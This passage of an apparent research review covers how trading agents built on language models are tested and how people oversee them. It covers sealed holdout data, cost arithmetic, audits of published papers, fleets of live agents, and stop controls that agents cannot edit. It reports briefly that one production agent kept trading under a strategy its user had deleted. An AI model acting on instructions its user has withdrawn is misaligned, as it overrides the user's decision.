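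Registration didn't make a weak strategy profitable either. Gencay registered a personal gold-trading system as a single trial. It had made 34% between 2007 and 2016 but lost 13% in the nine held-out years, when gold returned 257%.

The agent never saw the held-out results, but Gencay did, and most of the 53 later searches reused the same four years. This does little harm as long as the strategies fail, but a success on those years would now be weaker evidence than it would have been the first time.

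### One use of the held-out data

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system whose software allows the test data to be used only once. By default, a small language model with 7 billion parameters proposes hypotheses by filling in a form instead of writing code. Each hypothesis names a time of day, a condition based on earlier price movements, and one of two kinds of options trade. The program rejects near-copies of earlier ideas, so a budget of 50 trials covers 50 distinct hypotheses.

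Before the first trial, the program calculates a hash of the data, costs, budget and pass marks. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of its input changes. Each ledger entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if anyone edits or deletes an old trial, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches.

The data has three stages: discovery, validation and a final holdout. At most three candidates go from discovery to validation. The program opens the holdout only on a person's explicit instruction, and it writes a permanent receipt first, so even a crash uses up the single attempt.

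At every stage, a candidate must pass all the gates. It must make a profit after both normal and higher costs, trade often enough, and remain profitable in at least 95% of resamples of its weekly results. Resampling whole weeks matters because trades opened on the same day are affected by the same market movements. Barton and colleagues found that treating such trades as independent made their error margins about 2.5 times too narrow.

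The most instructive case is a rule for trading options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. On Mondays and Tuesdays, the rule sold a put option that expired the same day and bought another with a lower strike price. The seller of this spread receives a payment and keeps all of it unless the fund falls below the higher strike price. The maximum loss is the gap between the two strike prices, called the width, minus the payment. The rule traded only when the payment exceeded 10% of the width.

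| Stage | Period | Trades | Average profit per trade (% of width) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | January 2024 – August 2025 | 221 | 5.69 | 2.94 |
| Validation | August 2025 – February 2026 | 43 | 4.82 | 3.34 |
| Holdout | February – August 2026 | 72 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The rule passed eight of the nine holdout gates, but it lost money in one half of the period, so the system rejected it. A researcher who trusted a validation ratio above 3 would have approved it. The evidence justified the rejection, but six months is a short test. If these ratios are annual, the standard error of the last one is about 1.4, so the rule could still be good, with a true ratio of 2.

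Zhang reports two results that survived from about two dozen sets of tests. In one, shares with a high proportion of their trading outside public exchanges tended to have lower returns afterwards. The relationship was negative in every year from 2021 to 2026, with t-statistics between −3.1 and −5.8 for horizons of one to 20 days. A t-statistic of −5.8 is far beyond what luck would produce in a few hundred tests.

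The other finding is that the biggest losers on days when the whole market crashes tend to recover. It needs confirmation more than the first, because the hypothesis registered for those tests was that large moves would continue. Zhang presents both as research findings, not trading strategies.

The validation gates missed several faults at first. An options trade that profited from overnight rises in the S&P 500 passed them all, but 56% of its profit came from the index going up. Zhang now requires such trades to show a profit after subtracting the market's movement. In another test, buying funds after a 20-day fall and buying them after a 20-day rise both passed the first stage, because nearly any purchase made money in that market.

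One of the 138 hypotheses about bitcoin contracts passed, and it used trading volume from the same period it was supposed to predict. Zhang also used up one holdout set before measuring the trading costs that the test assumed. These faults were all in the parts that people had fixed in advance, so restricting the agent couldn't have prevented them.

### AQuA's positive result

AQuA has a similar design but a much better result. Its model-building agent proposes one change at a time to a configuration, such as a different network layer or training target. A fixed program then trains the neural network on US share prices and scores its forecasts of returns over the next 30 minutes. During the search, the agent sees scores only from the last part of the 2010–2019 training data.

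Guo and colleagues calculate the IC for each share over time instead of across shares. On data from 2021 to 2025, the chosen network had an IC of 0.084, compared with 0.061 for the best standard model and 0.025 for a simple linear model. A strategy that bought shares with high forecasts and sold short those with low ones had a Sharpe ratio of 2.15 after a cost of 2 basis points. Adjusting the size of its positions to recent volatility raised this to 2.50. The yearly ratio was lowest in 2021, at 1.7, and highest in 2022, at 3.5.

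The trading strategy may not have been tested as strictly as the network. Guo and colleagues tuned the strategy's parameters on a "training fraction" and scored them on the remainder, but don't say which dates each part covered. They also report how much each step in building the strategy raised its held-out ratio. If they kept those steps because the ratio rose, the 2.50 is partly the result of a search on the held-out data.

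The walk-forward version is more reliable because it sets every parameter from earlier data. Its Sharpe ratio was about 2.0, which over five years corresponds to a t-statistic of about 4.5 and is hard to attribute to luck. Someone would have to try more than 100,000 independent worthless strategies to get such a ratio by chance, and nothing suggests that anyone tried so many on the held-out years.

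Trading costs are the larger uncertainty. Suppose the strategy has an annual volatility of 10% and trades four times its capital each day. Each extra basis point of cost then cuts the annual return by about 10 percentage points and the Sharpe ratio by 1.0, so a cost of 4 basis points instead of 2 would cancel the whole walk-forward profit. At a quarter of that turnover, the same increase would lower the Sharpe ratio only to 1.5. Guo and colleagues don't report the turnover, so a reader can't tell which case is closer to the actual strategy.

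Guo and colleagues also don't disclose the language model, the network's exact inputs or the number of variants the agent scored. The missing number matters less than in Gencay's search, as long as the agent scored the variants on the earlier validation data. They acknowledge that nothing in the software stops an operator from looking at the test data, and that they haven't traded the strategy with real money.

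### Why the verdicts differ

The number of independent bets probably explains much of the difference between Gencay's results and AQuA's. As a rough rule, the Sharpe ratio before costs is the IC multiplied by the square root of the number of independent bets per year. With an IC of 0.03, 100 bets give a ratio of 0.3 and 10,000 give 3. AQuA forecasts returns over half-hour periods, while Gencay's best strategy ranked its shares once a month. The agents' tasks also differed, as Gencay's had to find a simple rule in daily data, while AQuA's only had to design a network that could learn from ten years of detailed prices.

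The language models could matter too, because GPT-4.1 and a model with 7 billion parameters are weak by the standards of late 2026. Two benchmarks tested much newer models on Chinese shares. Both used 2022 and 2023 as the search period and kept later data sealed, but their conclusions were nearly opposite.

*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) let nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, backtest up to five candidate strategies before committing to one. It tested the models at various levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 38 configurations. In 2024, only one configuration beat an equal investment in all the shares, gaining 18.4% compared with 17.1%.

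In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, Zhang, Yang and Meng (2026) gave four models seven research reports each and let them test ideas for seven rounds. A fixed rule then chose a varied set of signals from each run. In 19 of the 28 runs, the set had a Sharpe ratio of at least 2 on data from 2024 and 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol reached that ratio for all seven reports and Muse Spark 1.3 for three.

These results are compatible because the benchmarks measure different things. Zhang and colleagues ignore trading costs in their main score, remove returns that come from common traits such as company size, and compare the better half of the shares with the average. Qian and colleagues deduct trading costs and hold only the 75 top-ranked shares. Most of their models ranked shares with some skill, but for six of the nine, the second or third tenth of the ranking earned the most, and the portfolio bought only from the very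 top. Newer models therefore seem to find predictive signals, but a simple portfolio built from those signals may still trail the market.

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the four models performed similarly in the search period but differed on later data. The chosen signals had average search-period ratios between 3.7 and 3.9 for all four models. On later data, the combined signals averaged 4.5 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.3 for Muse Spark. The better models had proposed more varied ideas in each round.

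The fixed selection rule also did better than the models' own final choices, scoring an average of 48 out of 100 compared with 36. This supports taking the final choice away from the agent. However, the comparison slightly favours the rule, because the models had instructions to limit trading, which was not part of the score.

Sealing a data file doesn't remove information about the test period that a language model absorbed in training. GPT-4.1 came out in 2025, so its training data may cover much of Gencay's held-out period, and the newest models' training data may cover all of 2024. Such exposure would normally make the results look better, so it is a reason for more caution about the successes but can't explain the failures.

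One positive result in cryptocurrencies depended heavily on how the portfolio was built. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 search for signals in data from 2020 to 2022. From 2024, the combined signal had a Sharpe ratio of 1.55 after a cost of 5 basis points. But the fifth of tokens with the best scores lost 10% a year, so the profit came from selling short the fifth with the worst scores, which lost 53%. They say the advantage was concentrated in small tokens, and the strategy performed poorly when they weighted the tokens by market value.

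The effect of higher fees is also unclear. One table gives an annual return of 44.5% with a fee of 5 basis points, and another gives 1.6% with a fee of 10. At the reported turnover, the extra fee should lower the return by less than ten percentage points, so the two tables probably describe different portfolios. Huang and colleagues don't correct the result for the number of trials.

### The price of strictness

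Strict rules also reject signals that work. The table takes the two standards that Gencay used and applies them to single strategies of known quality. It assumes normally distributed returns, five search years with a luck threshold of 1.21, and four held-out years.

| True Sharpe ratio | Chance of a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 | Chance that the held-out interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 22% |
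| 1.0 | 2% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 85% |
| 2.0 | 55% | 98% |
| 2.5 | 89% | over 99% |

A strategy as strong as AQuA is reported to be would usually pass. A strategy with a true ratio of 1.0, which most investors would be glad to have, would almost never pass the first test and would pass the second about half the time.

The 0.95 requirement is stricter than it sounds. A strategy needs a measured ratio of about 1.95 to meet it, and the best of 102 independent worthless strategies would reach that level in fewer than one search in 1,000. GPT-4.1's best strategy, with a ratio of 1.69, would have passed a simpler correction. One worthless strategy has about a 0.008% chance of reaching 1.69, and multiplying this by 102 trials gives 0.8%, well below the usual 5% threshold. The strategy's held-out ratio was 0.18, which gives no reason to prefer the simpler correction, but one case can't show which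 correction is better.

In preliminary tests, Bai and Bian found that the deflated Sharpe ratio can also be too lenient when forecast periods overlap. If a signal predicts returns over 20 days and the researcher scores it every day, neighbouring results share 19 of those days, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of non-overlapping results would.

Requiring a strategy to pass every gate also rejects some good strategies. A good strategy with a 95% chance of passing each of nine independent gates would pass all nine only 63% of the time. Real gates overlap, so they usually reject fewer good strategies than this.

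In a near miss that Zhang describes, selling put spreads on the S&P 500 every day, without any timing rule, was profitable in both discovery and validation. The best version met seven of eight conditions and missed the last by 0.0135% of the spread's width. Zhang believes the profit is real and considers it payment for absorbing sudden market shocks, but didn't relax the condition. Keeping it was reasonable because the discovery data contained only three such shocks, too few to show whether the payment covers the losses.

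A restricted vocabulary can exclude good ideas before they are tested. In Bai and Bian's experiments, a search inside the vocabulary chose strategies that amounted to one or two independent ones, compared with five to nine for a language model's free proposals. The best results came from refining the language model's varied ideas within the vocabulary, although this comparison used only three random seeds. Zhang's current form covers two kinds of options trade, so it couldn't express either of the two findings that survived.

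An agent could make these losses permanent if its knowledge base records every rejected signal as a failure. It would then learn to avoid trend following, which was not certified mainly because nine years of data were too few. Recording such signals as unproven, along with their results and the amount of data used, would let a researcher test them again once enough new data exists.

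## What published tests and live trading show

Most evidence on trading agents comes from short backtests. Only a few studies have followed agents over many years or recorded their decisions before the outcome was known.

### An audit of 91 papers

For the audit of trading papers described earlier, Zhang drew 91 from a collection on trading with language models, and 75 of them contained a trading test. Zhang fixed the list of papers, the coding rules and five predictions before anyone coded a paper.

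| What the paper did | Share of the 75 papers |
|---|---|
| Deducted no trading costs | 51% |
| Deducted a flat rate | 40% |
| Estimated costs from market data | 9% |
| Controlled for leaked information | 28% |
| Reported a number of trials without adjusting for it | 31% |
| Adjusted the result for the number of trials | 9% |

The median test lasted 12 months, and a quarter lasted six months or less. Of the 54 papers that stated how many assets they used, 20 used ten or fewer.

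Zhang also looked separately at the 51 papers whose test period was not known to fall after the model's training cutoff, and found that 98% had no control for what the model might remember. The 28% in the table is a fairer summary, because the definition of this group had already excluded nearly every paper with a control. In addition, 29 of the 51 papers didn't give enough information to date the cutoff, so some of them may have tested after it.

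Two of the five predictions held and three failed. As predicted, tests were short and most of these 51 papers ignored leaked information. But Zhang also expected fewer than 10% of papers to report how many strategies they had tried, and 40% reported a count or an adjusted result. However, 13 of the 23 unadjusted counts gave only the number of random seeds, and excluding them lowers the share to 23%.

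The other two failed predictions were that shorter tests and tests without costs would have higher Sharpe ratios. Only 13 papers stated a usable ratio in the abstract or conclusion, too few to test either prediction. The median was 1.62 for the 11 that deducted costs and 3.46 for the two that didn't.

Language models coded the papers. A program checked that every supporting quotation appeared in the paper, but it couldn't check whether the quotation had been interpreted correctly. A second coder recoded 18 of the papers and agreed on costs every time and on leakage and trials in 89% of cases. The collection may not represent the whole field, and Zhang sells research tools and so has an interest in finding other people's tests inadequate. However, Zhang published the codes and quotations and reported the failed predictions as failures.

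Zhang proposes that every paper report six things:

1. The test dates and the number of assets.
2. The main model, its training cutoff, and whether the test came later.
3. The trading costs, and the cost at which the profit would disappear.
4. The number of strategies, prompts and settings tried.
5. A statistic adjusted for that number, such as the deflated Sharpe ratio.
6. A comparison with a benchmark or with random portfolios of similar composition.

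This would take a few lines in most papers, although it wouldn't expose a coding error.

### How costs erase an edge

The trading cost that would erase a profit depends on how often the strategy trades. If an agent's portfolio gains 6 basis points a day before costs and the agent replaces the whole portfolio every day, the gross return per trade is also 6 basis points.

*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) reports a median bid-ask spread of 3.4 basis points for about 1,000 large US companies. If fees and the effect of the investor's own orders on the price add 2 basis points on each side, buying and selling at that spread costs 7.4 basis points. A strategy that trades once a day and earns 6 basis points per trade before costs would therefore lose 1.4 basis points per trade. Over 252 trading days, a gross profit of about 15% would become a loss of about 3.5%.

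The general rule is

break-even cost of buying and selling = gross return per day / share of the portfolio replaced per day

| | Fast strategy | Slow strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Gross return per day | 6 bp | 4 bp |
| Share of the portfolio replaced per day | 100% | 20% |
| Break-even cost, equal to the gross return per trade | 6 bp | 20 bp |
| Actual cost of buying and selling | 7.4 bp | 7.4 bp |
| Net return per day | −1.4 bp | +2.5 bp |
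| Net return per year | −3.5% | +6.4% |

The slow strategy returns less than the fast one before costs, but it is the only one that makes a profit after costs. An agent that learns from gross returns would choose the fast strategy and store it as the better example.

Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, reviewed 12 multi-agent and two single-agent systems. They estimate that a system that trades daily loses 25 to 50 percentage points a year to trading costs if each round trip costs 10 to 20 basis points. Some of the most impressive published returns, such as 405% over three years for HedgeAgents and 114% over about 18 months for FinCon, exclude these costs. None of the eight systems with published trading results met more than two of the review's five standards for a reliable test.

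### Two decades instead of six months

A result can also depend on which few shares and months the researchers picked. FinMem's original test covered five shares over six months. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) retested FinMem and a similar agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 far weaker than those now available.

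Their software, FINSABER, selects new shares each year from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including some that later left the market, so the tests aren't limited to companies that survived. Each agent trades every share separately, and the table gives averages across shares for two ways of selecting them. ARIMA is a standard statistical forecasting method that uses only past prices.

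| | Random shares: Sharpe ratio | Random shares: annual return | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 6.7% | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 6.9% | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.10 | 14.0% |

FinMem did worse than buying and holding on every measure. FinAgent had the highest return of any method on recent winners, but it took much more risk than ARIMA for nearly the same profit. GPT-4o-mini's training data may cover most of the test years, which should have helped both agents.

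Li and colleagues conclude that the agents have no real skill, which is somewhat stronger than their evidence on FinAgent supports. After they subtracted the effect of the market, FinAgent still returned 6.6% a year on recent winners. That could easily be luck (p = 0.35), but the test was too imprecise to rule out a useful advantage.

They also found that both agents were too cautious in good years and too aggressive in bad ones. In years when the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.61 for buying and holding and 0.12 for FinAgent. The finding about bad years is based only on 2008, the one year the index lost at least 20%, when the ratios were −0.28 for buying and holding, −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem.

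A widely repeated example from this study compares two runs of FinMem on Microsoft shares that must have differed in more than their dates. FinMem returned 23% in its original test and −22% in a test that ran two months longer, which Nguyen and Pham consider a sign of overfitting. But Li and colleagues took the second figure from another research group's run. Microsoft shares rose during the extra two months, and FinMem would have had to lose 37% in that time to get from one figure to the other.

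Li and colleagues' reruns of the original six months better illustrate how fragile the result was. FinMem made 13% on Microsoft with GPT-4o and lost 7% with GPT-4o-mini.

### Market exposure and skill

An agent can make money without choosing good investments, just by holding shares while the market rises. Beta measures a portfolio's exposure to the market. A portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to move half as much as the market, as it would if half the money were in an index fund and half in cash. In 2022, when the S&P 500 fund SPY lost 18.6%, such a portfolio would have lost about 9%, beating the market by about nine percentage points without any skill in choosing investments.

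Wang separated exposure from skill in 91 runs of six models. For each run, a regression estimated how much of the return came from the market and from three common traits of shares: company size, growth and recent price rises. Only the rest, the unexplained return, could reflect skill in choosing shares. Investors call it alpha, a word they also use for a signal.

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Llama 3.2 3B. They are small or mid-sized, and much stronger models are available. Each could hold shares in up to ten of 56 large US companies and made decisions every fifth trading day. The table shows runs in which Wang hid company names and dates from the models.

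| Period | Model averages, lowest to highest | SPY | Simple trend-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, rising market | −0.6% to 8.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| 2022, falling market | −8.4% to 1.4% | −18.6% | −5.9% |
| 2020, crash and recovery | 0.9% to 25.4% | 17.2% | 67.4% |

All six models beat SPY in 2022, mainly because they held so much cash. In 2020 their timing was poor. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

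No run had a significant unexplained return. This is weak evidence about any single run, because the standard error was about 7 percentage points a year and even an excellent agent could have fallen short of significance. The average unexplained return over all 91 runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes meaningful skill in the typical run unlikely. In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return.

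Wang also replaced each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same industry on the same day. An agent without skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random choices on average, and the runs averaged the 54th. The models that traded actively preferred companies with good news, but removing the headlines changed returns by only −0.3 percentage points (95% interval −3.4 to 2.7).

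Part of the explanation is that prices absorb news quickly. In the 2026 data, Wang found no measurable gain left an hour after a headline appeared. A backtest that matches headlines to prices by date can hide this. In such a test, a simple rule that bought after good company news and sold short after bad news appeared to earn 32 basis points per trade. When Wang used the exact publication times and traded at the next open, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed.

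The agents were much better at following instructions than at choosing stocks. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain reduced the share of its money in stocks by 30 percentage points and its largest loss from a peak by 9 points.

### Two fleets of agents in production

The largest record of agents in everyday use covers two services run by DX Research Group. Barton and colleagues, who work at the group, describe the services in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*.

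| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 26 February – 18 March | 8 June – 15 August |
| Money | Real, deposited by users | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000 at live prices, with 5,035 real-money transactions |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599, of which 91 to 117 were active at a time |
| Assets | 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that trade mainly on popularity | About 100 perpetual futures, contracts that follow a price and have no expiry date |
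| Model | Qwen3-235B | Mostly Qwen3.7-Plus |

Stronger models than these two are available. Neither fleet showed any ability to predict prices.

In the first fleet, 16% of accounts made a profit and the median account lost about half its value. Each trade cost 2.3%, so 15 rounds of buying and selling at unchanged prices would halve an account. The median loss is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the model's forecasts.

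The first fleet shows how closely similar agents can move together. Of the 3,454 active accounts, 1,544 bought the same token within an hour on 1 March, the kind of crowding that also concerns regulators. All the accounts used the same model and could choose from only 12 tokens, so some overlap was inevitable, but an even split would have put fewer than 300 accounts in each.

Fees account for less of the second fleet's losses. By 26 July it had lost $217,000 at a standard fee and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Over four days in August, 41% of its completed trades made money, compared with 50% for retail traders on the same exchange.

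That comparison rests on only 353 completed trades by the agents, many of them exposed to the same market moves. If the standard error is 2.5 times the usual one, as Barton and colleagues found for their data, it is about 6.5 percentage points, and a nine-point gap could be chance. The retail traders also came from the exchange's leaderboard, so they may not represent ordinary customers.

The evidence on risk is stronger, because it covers 6,400 positions. The median agent used leverage of 5, so $100 of its own money controlled a $500 position. Barton and colleagues sorted the positions into six groups by how much the price had been moving, and median leverage was 5 in every group.

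| | Calmest sixth | Most volatile sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly price move | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Effect on the agent's own money at leverage of 5 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| Positions the exchange closed by force | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

An agent would have needed leverage of about 0.9 to take the same risk in the most volatile group as in the calmest. Users share responsibility for the agents' leverage because the risk setting they chose strongly influenced it. Results in real trading would probably have been worse, since the simulation closed failing positions about half as readily as the exchange does and ignored some costs.

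The choice of contracts listed in the prompt also influenced what the agents bought. The prompt listed the three contracts that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three with the highest trading volume. These contracts attracted 46.5% of new positions, while random selection would have given them 8.9%. Agents chose the third-biggest riser 1.75 times as often as the fourth (95% interval 1.49 to 2.06), although the prompt left out the fourth and the two otherwise hardly differed. An agent's written reasons for a purchase wouldn't show that it depended partly on a programmer's decision to list three contracts in each category.

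Stored records also caused problems. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to earn less, though this may be because losing agents had more to write about.

Fixed exit rules would have helped more than better explanations. When Barton and colleagues replayed the trades, automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result by 39 basis points. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried made the fleet profitable.

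### Scores recorded before the market opened

The best evidence of skill comes from Chen and Pu, who recorded a model's forecasts every night from April 2025 to January 2026. They used the web version of an unnamed model, which they describe as a leading US model, and switched to each new version as it came out. The model searched the internet and scored about 1,000 large US companies from −5 to +5. Since they saved the scores before trading began, neither the model nor its sources could contain the outcome.

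They then calculated the return from buying the 20 highest-scoring companies at each day's open and holding them until the next day's open, with more money in larger companies. Nobody traded the portfolio. It would have gained about 50%, compared with 26% for an index of the same companies. According to the text of the paper, the unexplained return was 18.4 basis points a day (t-statistic 2.46) and the Sharpe ratio was 2.43. The lowest-scoring companies did not do significantly worse than expected.

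The paper's tables give different figures for the same portfolio and the same 158 days: an average daily return of 33.4 basis points and a Sharpe ratio of 3.23. The smaller figures are more plausible, because the portfolio would have gained more than 70% at that daily return.

Even the smaller figure may overstate the model's skill. Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft were each in the portfolio on more than half of the days, and shares like these usually move at least as much as the market. Yet the portfolio's estimated beta was only about 0.3. A likely reason is that the portfolio's returns run from one open to the next, while the standard published market returns run from close to close. If Chen and Pu used the published returns without adjusting them, the regression would have underestimated the beta and counted part of the market's rise as skill.

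A direct comparison with the index avoids this problem. The gap between 50% and 26% is about 11 basis points a day. That would still be a large advantage if it lasted, but nine months in which big technology companies did well are not enough to establish it.

The number of versions tested matters less here than in an agent's search. Chen and Pu report results for four forecast horizons and several portfolio sizes, and a t-statistic of 2.46 would remain significant after a correction for three independent tests but not for four. However, these versions overlap heavily, and the portfolios of the top 10, 50 and 100 companies also had significant unexplained returns.

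Trading costs are unlikely to erase this result. The model replaced 57.4% of the 20 companies each day, and their average spread was 1.63 basis points, so trading cost about 0.9 basis points a day. By the formula above, the break-even cost is 32 basis points for the paper's return of 18.4 basis points a day, and 19 for its advantage of 11 over the index. An investor with enough money to move prices could face costs of 19 basis points, but a small investor trading large US companies should pay much less.

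Chen and Pu's model had two advantages over Wang's agents. It chose its own sources instead of reading a few supplied headlines, and it could pick from about 1,000 companies instead of 56. Either advantage, or luck, could explain its better result. Chen and Pu are still collecting scores, so a longer record may settle the question.

### Live contests and newer models

Some live results look even better but cover less time. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) describes an agent that combines language-model specialists with fixed rules. In a contest on live prices from 11 May to 26 June 2026, the agent made 13.5% trading Tesla shares, which fell 14.7%. It finished first, with a Sharpe ratio of 4.10.

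Over about 33 trading days, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is 2.8, so a ratio of 4.10 has a t-statistic of only 1.5. That ratio was also the highest of any agent entered, and it came from trading a single share. The agent's own developers warn that rankings over such short periods are unstable. On 4 June, the agent's gain on Tesla had been only 2.0%.

A longer live result has the same weakness. Nguyen and Pham list Sharpe ratios of 1.76 to 2.02 for QuantAgents (a different system from QuantAgent) in live trading on the Chinese and Hong Kong markets from the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. Even if trading lasted the full nine months, the t-statistics would be about 1.5 to 1.7.

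Skill at individual parts of the job doesn't guarantee a good return either. *LiveMACE* (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, trade in simulated accounts at live prices for a month. The models that used their tools best often didn't earn the most. The models in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) could explain financial concepts well but often struggled to identify important events and reason about them when trading simulated money.

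Much stronger models may do better, but the evidence so far is limited. Barton and colleagues gave three models, including Claude Fable 5, 416 recorded trading situations from only seven days. All three fell short of the best possible outcome by nearly the same amount, 263 to 264 basis points. Claude Fable 5 repeated its own choices more consistently, but it cost about 25 times as much as Qwen3.7-Plus.

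Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, gave 200 agents simulated accounts of $100,000 each and let them trade at live prices from 1 to 9 October 2026. Each agent ran on one of the newest models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. Together the agents gained 0.62%, while SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, gained 1.86%. Only 35 accounts beat SPY. GPT-6.1 Sol's accounts trailed it by the least, mainly because they kept 82% of their money in the fund.

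Seven days is too short to show whether these models have skill. The 200 accounts also provide less evidence than 200 independent ones would, because agents that share a model and read the same news mostly make the same bets. All 50 Claude Opus agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Ten of the agents couldn't communicate with the others, yet five of those ten bought in the same second.

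## Human oversight, trading controls and regulation

A strategy that has passed its statistical tests can still lose money because of a faulty order, a change in the agent's language model or a market pattern that fades. Someone has to decide how much money the agent may trade and what will make it stop trading. The law settles some of these questions, but most of what regulators have published about AI agents is advice.

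### One strategy from approval to shutdown

Suppose an investment firm's agent has written a strategy that ranks 500 US shares every day. The strategy has an expected volatility of 10% a year and an estimated Sharpe ratio of 1.0 after corrections for luck. The firm might eventually let it trade $100 million. The firm could sensibly divide the decisions as follows.

| Step | Who decides | Main question |
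|---|---|---|
| Validation | A reviewer outside the team that runs the agent | Do the code, data and trial count support the result? |
| Trial with $2 million | The head of trading | Do real orders and costs match the backtest? |
| Full capital | The investment committee | How much can the firm afford to lose? |
| Position and loss limits | The risk team, through software the agent can't edit | Does this order stay within the limits? |
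| Change of model or knowledge base | The original reviewer | Does the new version behave like the approved one? |
| Stop | The software, or any of several named employees | Has something gone wrong? |
| Restart | The investment committee | Does the firm know the cause? |

The reviewer needs the power to refuse approval. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people who have the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the influence to get them fixed. A second agent can help by rerunning the code, but it may make the same mistakes as the first if both use the same language model.

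A three-month trial gives almost no evidence of whether the strategy is profitable, because the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio estimated over that period is 2. It measures trading costs much more precisely. If the cost of a trade typically varies by 20 basis points around its average, 5,000 independent trades will give the average to within about 0.3 basis points. But the cost will rise with the amount invested. By a common rule of thumb, an order's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size, so orders 50 times as large would move prices about seven times as much. The firm should therefore add capital in stages and measure costs again at each one.

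Position limits are simple to set, for example at 2% of capital in any one share. Loss limits are harder, because a good strategy will also hit them sooner or later. With normally distributed returns, the average time until a strategy falls by a given amount from its previous peak is

average time in years = (σ² / 2μ²) × (eˣ − 1 − x), where x = 2μ × limit / σ²

Here μ is the average annual return and σ the annual volatility. For a worthless strategy the formula reduces to (limit / σ)².

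| Largest fall allowed | Average time until a worthless strategy stops | Average time until a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 1 year | 2.2 years |
| 15% | 2.3 years | 8 years |
| 20% | 4 years | 25 years |

A 5% loss limit barely distinguishes the two strategies. A 20% limit distinguishes them well, but only after the firm has lost $20 million, and the firm could trade on a completely decayed signal for years before reaching that limit. Loss limits protect capital, but the firm needs other measurements to detect decay. The daily correlation between the scores and subsequent returns gives an earlier warning because it uses all 500 shares, although it can still take years to reveal decay in a weak signal.

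Whether a change to the agent requires a new approval depends on what the agent does. If it wrote a fixed formula, a new language model leaves that formula unchanged and affects only the agent's later proposals. If the agent makes the trades itself, a new model, prompt or tool could produce a different strategy under the same name. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, warns that an agent's actions can change when it receives new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

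In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) suggest keeping the model version unchanged between reviews, repeating a standard set of tests, and archiving the prompts, outputs and model identifiers for each decision. A knowledge base is harder to hold constant because it may change every day. One solution is to have the live agent read a frozen copy and to approve new records in batches after comparing the agent's decisions with and without them.

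The stop control has to work without relying on the agent. It should block new orders and cancel pending ones, but the firm still owns the shares it has already bought. Selling $100 million of shares at once could cost more than holding them for a day, so the firm should settle in advance who decides when to sell.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case for automatic limits is a software error at Knight Capital that did not involve AI. Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, the error made it send millions of unwanted orders, and it lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

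Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the flag, or switch, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

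When the market opened, the eighth server received orders with the flag and ran Power Peg, whose check for when to stop no longer worked. It generated about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with a net long position of $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of $3.15 billion in 74 others.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior employees saw the positions growing, but their monitoring program didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it couldn't block orders. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

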